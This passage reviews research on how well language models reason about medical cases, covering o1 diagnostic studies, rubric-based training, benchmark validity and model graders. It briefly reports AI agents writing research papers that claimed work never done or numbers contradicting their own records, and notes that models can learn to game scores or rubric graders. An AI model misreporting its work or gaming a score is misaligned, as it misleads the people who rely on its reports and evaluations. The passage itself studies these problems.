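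A model with only this training tends to settle on whatever answer usually follows such a description. The extra training that produces reasoning models counteracts this tendency. On hard problems the first plausible answer is often wrong, and the model succeeds more often when it lists several candidates, checks each against the facts and drops those that don't fit, so it learns to write that way. For the feverish woman, it might write that a kidney infection would explain both the fever and the back pain, then that she has no pain on passing urine, and move an infected heart valve up the list because bacteria from the valve can lodge in the spine. It does this without being given a list of diagnoses to choose from, and it can drop a hypothesis halfway through.

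This account assumes that habits learned on problems with checkable answers carry over to patients for whom nobody can check which plan is best. No theory guarantees this, so the argument depends on how the models perform.

### Five experiments on written cases

Brodeur and colleagues ran five experiments on written cases with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, and a sixth on real patients with the finished version, o1.

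The largest set of written cases was 143 NEJM case conferences from 2021 to 2024. The model wrote a ranked differential diagnosis for each, and two internists on the team scored the list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the confirmed diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 70.7% to 84.8%) and in first place in 52%. The first figure rises to 97.9% if near misses are included, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). The researchers then asked the model which tests to order next. Its plan matched the hospital's in 87.5% of cases, and the graders considered it unhelpful in 1.5%.

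The model may have read some of these cases in training, so the researchers compared older cases with those published after its training text ended in October 2023. It succeeded on 87 of 109 older cases (79.8%) and 25 of 34 newer ones (73.5%). The difference could easily be chance, but 34 cases are too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory. It is also unclear how much of a case these scores depend on. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5 can put the right diagnosis in its top ten for 42% of such conferences from the first 50 word fragments or fewer.

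Three more experiments reused cases that physicians had already worked through in earlier studies.

- For written reasoning, the model worked through 20 teaching cases, each in four installments. At every stage it summarized the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses and justified the ranking. Graders scored the write-up on a ten-point scale for how well it documented the reasoning.
- For management, it answered questions about the next steps in five vignettes based on real patients. A panel of 25 physicians had helped to write the scoring rubric.
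- For diagnosis, it worked through six vignettes that researchers have never released publicly, so that no model could have memorized them. Fifty generalist physicians had done the same cases.

| Experiment | Measure | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians | Physicians using GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Perfect scores, out of 80 | 78 | 47 | 28 (senior), 16 (in training) | Not compared |
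| Management | Median score | 86% | 42% | 34% | 41% |
| Diagnosis | Median score | 97% | 92% | 74% | 76% |

In the *Science* version, the model scored 89% on management, compared with 34% for physicians. This gap became the study's most widely quoted result, although it depends on one answer from the model to each of five cases. In the preprint, the gap is 49 points, with an interval from about 32 to 66, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the diagnosis experiment, the model scored 20 points higher than physicians without GPT-4, but the interval runs from just below zero to 41.

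In each of these experiments, two physicians graded the model's answers, and a third settled disagreements. They saw only the model's answers, because other graders had scored the physicians it was compared with months or years earlier. Any difference in strictness between the two sets of graders would therefore bias the comparison for or against the model.

The management rubric may also favor long answers. allenlimd's *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* reproduces in full a letter to *Science* noting that most of the rubric's items add points and almost none penalize an unnecessary test. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items, and an abdominal scan earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. A model that lists everything will therefore score much higher than a doctor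 who orders only the three tests most likely to settle the matter. This weakness is serious, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-4 can also write long lists and it scored only 42%.

The fifth experiment tested probability estimates. Given a short case, the solver estimated the chance of a disease, then revised the estimate after a positive or negative test result. The researchers compared the answers with ranges from published research and with those of 553 practitioners, about half of them physicians in training. They ran the model 100 times on each of the five cases. It did about as well as GPT-4 and came closer to the published range on only one test, the exercise stress test for heart disease. According to the letter, every group, human and machine, overestimated the chance of uncommon conditions.

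In the written reasoning cases, Brodeur and colleagues also counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss were listed by the model when it was given only the information a triage nurse would have. The median was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or the physicians. The preprint's claim of superhuman ability in every experiment is therefore too strong. The model was clearly ahead in documenting its reasoning and on the management rubric. It was probably ahead in diagnosing vignettes, and it had little or no advantage over GPT-4 in estimating probabilities.

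The comparisons with GPT-4 are also the best evidence in the study on whether step-by-step training helps, because GPT-4 had the broad training without that later stage. On 70 NEJM conferences that both models attempted, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 88.6% of them and GPT-4 in 72.9%. It doubled GPT-4's management score but barely improved on its diagnosis score, which was already 92%. OpenAI changed other things between the two models, so the extra training may not explain all of the improvement.

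### Real emergency patients

The sixth experiment matters most for this view because it used ordinary hospital records that nobody had tidied up for teaching. Brodeur and colleagues randomly chose 80 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They could not retrieve the data for one patient. Two physicians on the team read each patient's full record, including later visits, and decided what the final diagnosis was.

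The researchers then made three versions of each record, ending at different points in the patient's visit. The first ended at triage and contained the nurse's note, the patient's main complaint and first vital signs. The second ended after the emergency doctor's assessment and added the history, examination, laboratory results and imaging reports. The third ended at admission. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two senior internists each read the same text at every point and wrote a differential diagnosis.

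The two physicians who had settled the final diagnoses also graded the lists, this time blinded. A program cut every list to at most five diagnoses and spelled out the abbreviations, so that style would not reveal the author. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a machine, the graders answered "can't tell" about 84% of the time, so the blinding seems to have worked. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis or one very close to it. If the feverish woman had been among the patients, a list with "infected heart valve" in fourth place would have been correct.

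The preprint has these results for 79 patients:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The *Science* version covers 76 patients and has nearly the same figures. At triage, o1 succeeded for 67.1% of patients and the physicians for 55.3% and 50.0%. At admission, o1 succeeded for 81.6% and the physicians for 78.9% and 69.7%.

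These percentages come from only 76 patients, so each could be off by about 11 points in either direction. At triage the model was right for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. Because both assessed the same patients, that gap of nine could well be chance if one was right and the other wrong in more than about 20 cases. The model's 13-patient lead over the other physician is less likely to be chance. At admission the model was ahead of the better physician by two patients, which is no real difference. Brodeur and colleagues wrote that o1 did better than or on par with the physicians at each stage, and "on par" is the safer description once the full workup is available.

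Two internists are also a small sample of the profession. They differed by nine points at admission, far more than the better one differed from the model. Neither was an emergency physician, and neither had met the patients.

Even so, the experiment answers a common complaint about written cases, that a model does well only because an editor has already picked out the relevant facts. Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel and one of the study's senior authors, said in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". His claim is fair as a description of making diagnoses from text.

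The records were messy, but they already contained a lot of clinicians' reasoning. The triage data included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis. By admission, the text included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so some of o1's success there must come from reading the conclusions of people who had examined the patient. The internists had the same help, so the comparison is fair, but we learn little from it about how the model would have done without those doctors. The triage result is more impressive, both because o1 had less of this help and because its lead over the internists was larger.

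The experiment also left out patients whom the emergency department sent home. For many of them, the difficult question is whether anything serious is wrong. It scored only the diagnosis, although Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors are often more concerned with how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. A model could have listed the woman's infected valve and advised giving antibiotics before anyone had drawn her blood without lowering its score.

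### General models against medical products

If broad training is what matters, general models should do about as well as products made for medicine. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares three general models, GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two products that many clinicians use, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Both products search medical literature or reference articles and base their answers on what they find.

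All five systems answered 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They also replied to 500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published along with physicians' criteria for a good reply. GPT-5 had the highest score on both, and the two medical products had the lowest.

When the team submitted the work to *Nature Medicine*, one referee objected that OpenAI had made the test and that both the grader and the top scorer were OpenAI models (*Peer Review File*, 2026). Other objections were that the models might have seen the public questions in training and that no physician had read the answers. The researchers repeated the tests with newer models and replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies.

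The study also included a test that no model could have seen, made up of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their normal work. Twelve physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians rated each answer, without knowing which system had written it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in June 2026. The scores in the table come from the peer review file and from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

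| System | Exam questions correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Clinicians' questions, 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summary | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The systems differed least on the exam questions, where Claude answered only three more of the 500 correctly than OpenEvidence. The clinicians' questions are better evidence, and all 12 raters independently ranked the general models above the medical products. The raters agreed much less about individual answers, although their scores were seldom more than a point apart. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful or invented information. OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, so the researchers thought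 its weakness was communication more than knowledge. The questions may also favour the general models, because clinicians had originally chosen to ask a general chatbot.

The result is weaker evidence for breadth than it looks. OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are themselves language models, so both sides of the comparison had some broad training. Their makers keep the designs secret, and the products may do worse because they use an older model or because their searches retrieve the wrong passages. The general models could search too. Vishwanath and colleagues told the referees only that scale and reasoning across fields "may" matter more than tuning for medicine "for particular tasks". The other referee mentioned NOHARM, a safety test in which a medical product narrowly beat the best general model.

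*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the companies objected strongly. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the NYU team of hiding a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had earlier asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that it had refused. Eric Oermann, the study's senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. UpToDate said the sample was too small and could not be reproduced because the researchers had released only some of the clinicians' questions. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence outperformed the general models, but OpenEvidence had helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

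Marzyeh Ghassemi, who led the 2018 review of machine learning in health and took no part in the study, suggested that physicians may have preferred the general models partly because they are more fluent. She was not surprised that they won, because large models trained on many kinds of data often beat smaller specialized ones. Rodman, who also took no part in the study, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model. He is only one doctor, but his practice fits the idea that breadth helps most with open-ended questions.

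A more direct test of breadth is to try a general model with no extra medical training on patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) did this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. A Gemini model took histories from 100 people before their clinic appointments, and its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases.

### Replies and answers

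The first replies to the *Science* paper accepted most of the numbers but disputed how broadly they apply. Several appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Gustavo Carneiro, who works on AI at the University of Surrey, thought the paper was excellent but its press release was too optimistic, because the model had given second opinions based on notes and had not made decisions in real time. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London pointed out that the model had no access to scans, heart tracings or the patient in person, among other things.

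The researchers largely concede this. In an interview with Narang, in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Rodman said that when he sees a patient he examines them, hears the hesitation in a voice, reads the old records and phones people. He thinks models are very good at combining information a physician has already selected, or at questioning a patient in conversation, but not at all good at the rest of the investigation. Newer models can process images, and Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to choose its own questions and tests, so this may change. But by Rodman's description, the study provides evidence only about reasoning after someone has gathered most of the facts.

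Another objection is that the study was retrospective. The patients had already been through the hospital, and nobody acted on what o1 wrote. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist at the University of Edinburgh, said that a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as better care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield asked which patients the model got wrong, since its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who do not speak English. Rodman replies that the paper was meant to show only that the models' diagnostic ability was not just a product of artificial test cases. He and his colleagues want prospective trials, and he suggests using the models in the meantime to help catch doctors' mistakes.

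Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Rodman and several others from the *Science* study, tested that suggestion in *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*. They gave six models the records of 288 emergency visits after which the patient either returned and needed admission within three days or was moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within one day. Physicians who reviewed the records judged that the emergency staff had missed a chance to make the diagnosis in 39 of the visits. The models had to identify those visits.

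The models were only moderately good at finding missed diagnoses. For the patients who came back, the AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.73. For those who moved to intensive care, GPT-5 did best with 0.82, but when it had to answer yes or no it caught only 6 of the 18 missed diagnoses. As a filter with the right cut-off, the best model for each group would have roughly halved the reviewers' 24 hours of reading while catching at least 80% of the misses, although Marks and colleagues found those cut-offs on the same records. Spotting someone else's mistake is a different task from making a diagnosis, and the physicians agreed on only 82% of the visits. But spotting mistakes is close to the use that Rodman recommends, and the models were much less impressive at it than o1 had been at writing lists of diagnoses.

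The last objection, that OpenAI has since replaced o1 with better models, helps the defenders more than the critics. If a model from December 2024 could match internists at reading hospital notes, its successors should do at least as well. Faisal agrees that each generation has beaten the one before, and thinks written tests no longer distinguish the best models. Progress on real records may be less regular. Among the patients who returned to the hospital, Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher AUC (0.73) than the newer Claude Opus 4.6 (0.69), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

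## The view that the limit lies where answers cannot be checked

Sokol and colleagues put the limit at problems that have no single best answer, while Brodeur and colleagues think language models have already passed it. A third view is that the limit depends on whether someone can recognize a good answer reliably, cheaply and soon after it is given. If so, developers can train a model by trial and error, and it should become very good at the task, however open-ended the task looks. Without such checks, the model should improve slowly, even on a question with only two possible answers.

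This view puts hard diagnosis of the kind found in NEJM case conferences on the tractable side, next to retinal grading. A case could have thousands of possible answers, but a grader can usually check a proposed diagnosis against the pathologist's in seconds. Now suppose the feverish woman does have an infected valve, and her doctors must decide whether to operate. The answer is yes or no, but nobody can check it the next morning, because what counts is how she is a year later. The outcome is also confounded by other causes, since if she dies after the operation, the infection might have killed her anyway. And if she survives but can no longer live alone, whether the decision was right depends on what she values.

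Most clinical questions lie between these two, and even pathology is an imperfect check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research on breast biopsies in which pathologists agreed on 75.3% of readings overall but only 48% for borderline abnormalities. When pathologists read the same borderline biopsies twice, they matched their own earlier reading about half the time.

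### The general form of the view

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a general version of this claim in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, an essay announcing their new research organization, STABL. They ask whether AI could automate AI research, and don't apply the claim to clinical reasoning. They point out that most tests of that question use tasks where success is easy to verify. AI has improved rapidly on those tasks, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on them and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. One round of rejections can show that a gap exists but not that it is growing, and they plan to repeat the experiment with better models.

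A larger test in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Scientists at US national laboratories each contributed an unpublished idea for following up their own work and the conditions any paper on it would have to meet. Nine AI agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

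This result also complicates the view, because the scientists' conditions made it possible to mark work that had no known right answer. Some open-ended tasks can therefore be checked. The difficulty is that a specialist had to write the conditions for each problem by hand.

### Why training needs a score

How easily answers can be checked matters because reasoning models get their extra training through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good solution, but a person or program has to score every attempt.

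In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had their model write 16 answers to each question during training. They had about 20,000 medical questions, so one pass through them would produce 320,000 answers. A program can quickly score that many sums or pieces of code, but it would be impractical to have doctors mark that many treatment plans or to wait a year for each patient's outcome.

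A bad score can also do more harm than no score, because the model learns to do whatever raises it. One common workaround is to train a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, but Gunjal and colleagues note that such models tend to pick up superficial features, such as length and formatting.

### Turning a free-text answer into a score

Rubrics are the main attempt to get around this problem. A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth some number of points. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

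Suppose a doctor describes the feverish woman and asks what to do next. The rubric below is invented but follows the pattern of HealthBench, in which physicians assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes several blood cultures before giving antibiotics | +10 | 10 | 10 |
| Names an infected heart valve as a possible cause | +8 | 8 | 8 |
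| Orders an ultrasound scan of the heart | +6 | 6 | 6 |
| Raises the possibility of a spinal infection | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists the changes that should prompt an urgent review | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sends her home with antibiotic tablets before any result is back | −9 | 0 | −9 |
| Total, out of 32 | | 24 | 23 |

Reply A scores 24 out of 32, or 75%. Reply B meets every positive criterion but loses nine points for sending home a woman who may have bacteria growing on her heart valve, so it scores 23, or 72%. Most doctors would call A incomplete and B dangerous, but their scores differ by only three percentage points. Because training works by comparing answers with one another, a model trained on this rubric would learn almost nothing from the difference.

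Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* by giving no points to any answer that contains an error from a list of safety-critical errors. Under their rule, A would still score 75% and B would score zero.

### Training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI turned rubrics into training scores. In the simplest version, the score is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, avoiding a named pitfall 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. A question with a known answer is then a rubric with one criterion, whether the answer matches.

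Language models wrote most of the rubrics, producing 7 to 20 criteria for each question after reading a reference answer. In a second version, the grader reads the rubric and gives one overall mark, which worked better than adding up fixed weights. The researchers used this version to train a small open model on one part of HealthBench, then tested it on 1,000 conversations from the rest.

| Source of the training score | HealthBench score |
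|---|---|
| Grader's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Grader's overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, and they worked on medical conversations that have no single right answer. But a rubric written without a reference answer did no better than an overall mark given with a reference answer (32.0% and 31.7%). Much of the benefit seems to come from someone supplying a good answer beforehand, as this view would lead us to expect. A rubric makes existing knowledge of what is good easier to apply, but does not supply that knowledge when nobody has it.

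These models were also trained and tested on the same kind of rubric, so they may partly have learned to score well with rubric graders. Another of their experiments is somewhat reassuring, because a model trained on science rubrics scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on a hard multiple-choice science exam than one trained on overall marks.

### How developers build medical rubrics

HealthBench (2025), the best-known set of medical rubrics, has 5,000 conversations, with criteria from 262 physicians that cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. Its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, focuses on clinicians' own work. According to *MDIA* (2026), OpenAI narrowed 15,079 conversations to 525 tasks from 50 countries and 26 specialties. In 115 of them, the clinician sends a second message refining the question, which is closer to how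 doctors consult a colleague.

*MeditronFO* (2026) reports that changing the language model that grades HealthBench can shift a score by 6 to 12 points. Physicians also disagree about grading. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 29,511 judgments of whether a reply met a criterion, most of them made by two physicians, and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5%. A separate group of physicians had sorted the conversations by type of uncertainty. Graders disagreed on 13.2% of judgments where the case held no uncertainty, 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, and 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous.

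Medical uncertainty on its own did not make the grading less reliable, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to write rubrics for uncertain cases. But physicians can agree that a reply admits the evidence is mixed and still disagree about which treatment to give. The sorting also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Zhao and colleagues tried to make each criterion easier to justify. Fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals produced a benchmark of 1,536 items with 6,411 criteria. They linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook, so a reader who doubts a score can look up the passage behind it. Zhao and colleagues tested ten language models at three levels.

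| Level | Items | What the model receives | Scores of the ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question | 97.5% to 99.7% |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A clinical question and the facts needed to answer it | 29.2% to 65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports | 365 | A full report with little context and no stated problem | 18.2% to 44.7% |

These scores fit the third position, being near-perfect where one answer is right and poor where the model has to work out what matters. But the levels also differ in format and scoring, and Zhao and colleagues warn against attributing the drop to difficulty alone. On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77.0% of the points for spotting relevant findings but only 16.5% of those for matching the findings to evidence. To earn the evidence points, an answer had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline,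 although the prompt did not ask for one. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose those points.

Recommendations about what to do next scored just as badly, at 16.0%, and that result is harder to dismiss. But no physicians took the test, and they might also have left out many of the steps that the rubric's writers expected.

The automated grader matched a majority vote of three physicians about as well as individual physicians matched their colleagues. Physicians agreed least about whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly to the particular patient. This part of the task is closest to clinical reasoning, and the experts found it hardest to check.

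### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric gives no credit for anything its writers did not foresee. If the feverish woman had once told a nurse that she would never have another heart operation, a reply that took this into account would earn nothing extra under the rubric above. A correct diagnosis that the writers had not thought of would earn nothing either.

A high rubric score can also hide errors. In an October 2026 survey of rubrics for clinical reasoning, Jiang and colleagues describe a test of long expert documents in nine fields, including medicine. On average, models touched on more than two-thirds of the checklist items, but the best model scored only 33.4 out of 100 when accuracy also counted. Rubrics may also favor long answers. When Zhao and colleagues asked two models for more or less detail, scores rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters.

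The choice of weights matters as much as the choice of criteria. Jiang and colleagues report a study by Ismail and colleagues, who wrote five difficult scenarios with 184 weighted criteria. An unweighted count of the criteria met would have made the models look competent, but they met only 32% to 42% of the criteria critical to safety, compared with 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes ones.

Jiang and colleagues found no single instrument that covers all of clinical reasoning. Existing rubrics do fairly well on how a solver summarizes the problem, ranks diagnoses and chooses a plan. Instruments for other parts are newer and narrower. One uses 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases to measure whether a model changes its diagnosis when a single changed detail alters the correct one. Nothing they found tests whether a model notices that a later entry in a patient's record overrides an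 earlier one, as when a culture result rules out the first diagnosis. Instruments are weakest at testing whether a model's written reasons are the ones that led to its answer, which a grader cannot tell from the text. The survey may not be complete, since one person screened the sources and kept no complete log of the search.

### When the check measures the wrong thing

An easy check is useful only if it measures what matters. In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should have to demonstrate this for medical benchmarks, and applies the standard to MedQA, a widely used set of questions from the US licensing exam.

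Researchers took the correct answer to each exam question, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and found ten real patients whose doctors had written the same one in their assessment and plan. They then tested seven models on both the questions and the patients' notes. If the exam measured usable medical knowledge, a model that got a question right should usually get the matching patients right too.

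| Model | Exam questions correct | Real cases correct | Real cases correct where the exam answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |

Llama 3 came second to last on the exam and first on the real cases. GPT-4 was about as likely to be right about a matching patient whether or not it had answered the exam question correctly. It also declined to answer many of the real cases, which lowered its score for reasons that may have little to do with knowledge. Alaa and colleagues concede that the matching was crude, because two patients with the same diagnosis can present very different problems. These models are now old, but newer ones do not remove the weakness, because it lies in the exam.

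This adds a condition to the third position. Licensing questions are reliable, cheap and quick to mark, so they pass its test easily. A developer who trains on them will see scores rise, but those scores might be a poor measure of how well the model handles patients. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between a test and what it claims to measure can misdirect research.

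### Objections

Doctors also learn despite poor feedback. An emergency doctor who sends a feverish patient home may never hear what happened next, yet doctors get better at such decisions with experience. They learn from teachers, books and other people's reasoning as well as from outcomes, and language models can learn from much of the same material. A learner may therefore not need a score for every answer.

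The specialists' disagreement over sepsis suggests that how well doctors learn under these conditions is less certain than the objection assumes. If expert judgment is unreliable where feedback is poor, a model could match the experts fairly easily, but showing that it had surpassed them would be very hard.

Another objection is that rubrics can cover much of management. Physicians helped to write one for o1-preview's management vignettes, and most of the steps for the feverish woman can be listed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work in which training on a mixture of checkable and rubric-scored problems beat training on either alone. I think this objection holds for routine management, where doctors already know what good care includes, but not where they don't know, because there the rubric records only a panel's opinion.

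The broadest objection to this view is that skills transfer. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that verifiability is a matter of degree and that models apply what they learn on easily checked tasks to others. He thinks critics confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On another benchmark, models rate conceptual arguments in philosophy and AI safety, and their ratings are on course to match those of experts in 2028. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

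The medical evidence offers him some support. Extra training on checkable problems is one likely reason why o1-preview did so much better than GPT-4 on the management vignettes, where several plans may be defensible. But progress can be shown only on tasks that people have found some way to check. The legal tasks and the philosophical arguments, for example, had expert graders. Rapid progress on them is a good reason to think that the uncheckable region is smaller than it looks, but it is weak evidence about decisions where even experts cannot tell who was right.

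### What would count against the view

The third position can be tested, even though nobody could show that a model does well at something uncheckable, because the position is about whether answers can be checked cheaply and quickly enough for training. A check that is far too slow for training can still be used once to evaluate a model. A randomized trial could assign some patients to doctors who plan treatment with a model's advice and others to doctors who plan without it, then compare how the patients are a year later. If the model's advice led to better outcomes, and newer models widened the lead about as fast as they have improved at diagnosis, although nobody had trained them on such outcomes, the results would be strong evidence against the position.

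Failure on tasks whose answers can be checked would also count against this view. Suppose developers trained models extensively on raw hospital records with diagnoses that pathologists later confirmed, and the models stopped improving while still much worse than good clinicians. Something else would then have to explain the limit, such as facts missing from the record because nobody asked the patient.

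## Do scores on written cases measure reasoning?

A model can score highly on written cases without reasoning through them, although Brodeur and colleagues treat high scores as evidence of reasoning. Suppose a model gets credit for naming an infected heart valve as the most likely cause of the feverish woman's illness. It may have connected her artificial valve, fever and back pain. But it could have earned the same score because it had read the case in training, or had learned that teaching cases about artificial valves usually end with that diagnosis. Or a generous grader may have given it the point for writing only "a serious infection".

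Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time, such as the grader, the amount of text, the wording of the question or the age of the case, and seeing how the score changes.

### Changing the grader

The best evidence on grading comes from *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, by a team that includes Rodman and other members of Brodeur's group. They gathered 9,217 scores that physicians had given to open-ended answers in earlier studies. Clinicians wrote some of the answers and AI models wrote the rest. The collection, called GRAND-ROUNDS, covers the main kinds of case on which Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview and o1. The team had eight language models score the same answers using the same rubrics.

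The table shows how often three of these models came close to the physicians' score, and how often two physicians' scores were close to each other. "Close" means a difference of at most one point on a scale of 0 to 5 in the first two rows, and at most 10% of the maximum score in the others.

| Task | Two physicians | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM conferences | 92% | 87% | 83% | 74% |
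| Emergency patients | 88% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Written reasoning | 77% | 75% | 78% | 82% |
| Diagnostic vignettes | 67% | 30% | 68% | 28% |
| Management vignettes | 95% | 71% | 80% | 84% |

No model matched the physicians on every task. When the models graded the same answers to the diagnostic vignettes, Gemini gave an average of 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. This 17-point spread is almost as large as o1-preview's 20-point lead over physicians on the same kind of vignette, and different graders had marked o1-preview's answers and the physicians' answers.

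The models were not consistently lenient. Claude was the harshest of the three on the NEJM conferences, giving an average of 71%, and the most generous on the emergency patients. Physicians gave the conference answers 88% on average, more than any of the models did, so if those answers were marked too generously, it was by the physicians.

As a remedy, the team trained a grader called PrecepTron on physicians' scores, using between 2 and 46 scored cases per task. It is an open model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. Training raised its agreement with physicians on the diagnostic vignettes from 46% to 61%. When it rescored five published studies, including the one on emergency patients, it reproduced their main findings. That is reassuring about the comparisons between models and doctors, because the same grader scored both. But PrecepTron learned its standards from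 the same panels of physicians, so it would repeat any mistake they shared.

Weaker models can be very poor graders. In *CLExEval*, Ajmal, Roy and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to grade 142 answers that their medical panel had marked as failures, and gave the models the correct diagnoses. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the answers. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model tuned for medicine, passed every answer for which it returned a valid score.

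Models used as graders might also favor models from their own family. The GRAND-ROUNDS team found no systematic sign of this among the three large models, but Agha and colleagues cite a medical chat benchmark where such favoritism shifted scores by up to 10 points. In their planned study, no model will grade its own family, and they will use automated grading at scale only if it first agrees well enough with human experts. They expect results in winter 2027.

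### The first forty words

PrecepTron also let the team score thousands of answers to unfinished cases. They gave GPT-5 the opening of a case, asked for its answer, added a few more words and asked again. They measured the text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Fifty tokens is about 40 words, while the full presentation of an NEJM case runs to about 1,080. To keep GPT-5 from answering from memory, they used 50 conferences published from 2025 onward, after its training text ended.

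Given 50 tokens or fewer, GPT-5 included the right diagnosis in a list of ten for 21 of 50 cases (42%). A list of three included it for 7 cases (14%), and the first choice was right for 6 (12%). With so few cases, the true rate for the list of ten could reasonably be anywhere between about 29% and 56%.

Allowing GPT-5 to list ten diagnoses instead of one raised its score from 12% to 42%. In about 15 of the 21 cases where its list included the correct diagnosis, it ranked another disease higher. A list of ten can cover many of the conditions that could bring such a patient to a teaching hospital without deciding between them. That decision requires the examination, blood tests and scans, which come later in the case text.

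By comparison, o1-preview listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of full NEJM cases and ranked it first in 52%. The comparison is rough because the models, cases and graders all differ, but it suggests that a model may be able to get more than half of a typical list score from the opening lines, and less than a quarter of a first-place score. The first-place score is therefore a better measure of whether a model has used the rest of the case. A long list is still useful in practice, because an infected valve in fourth place might prompt the feverish woman's doctor to order an ultrasound.

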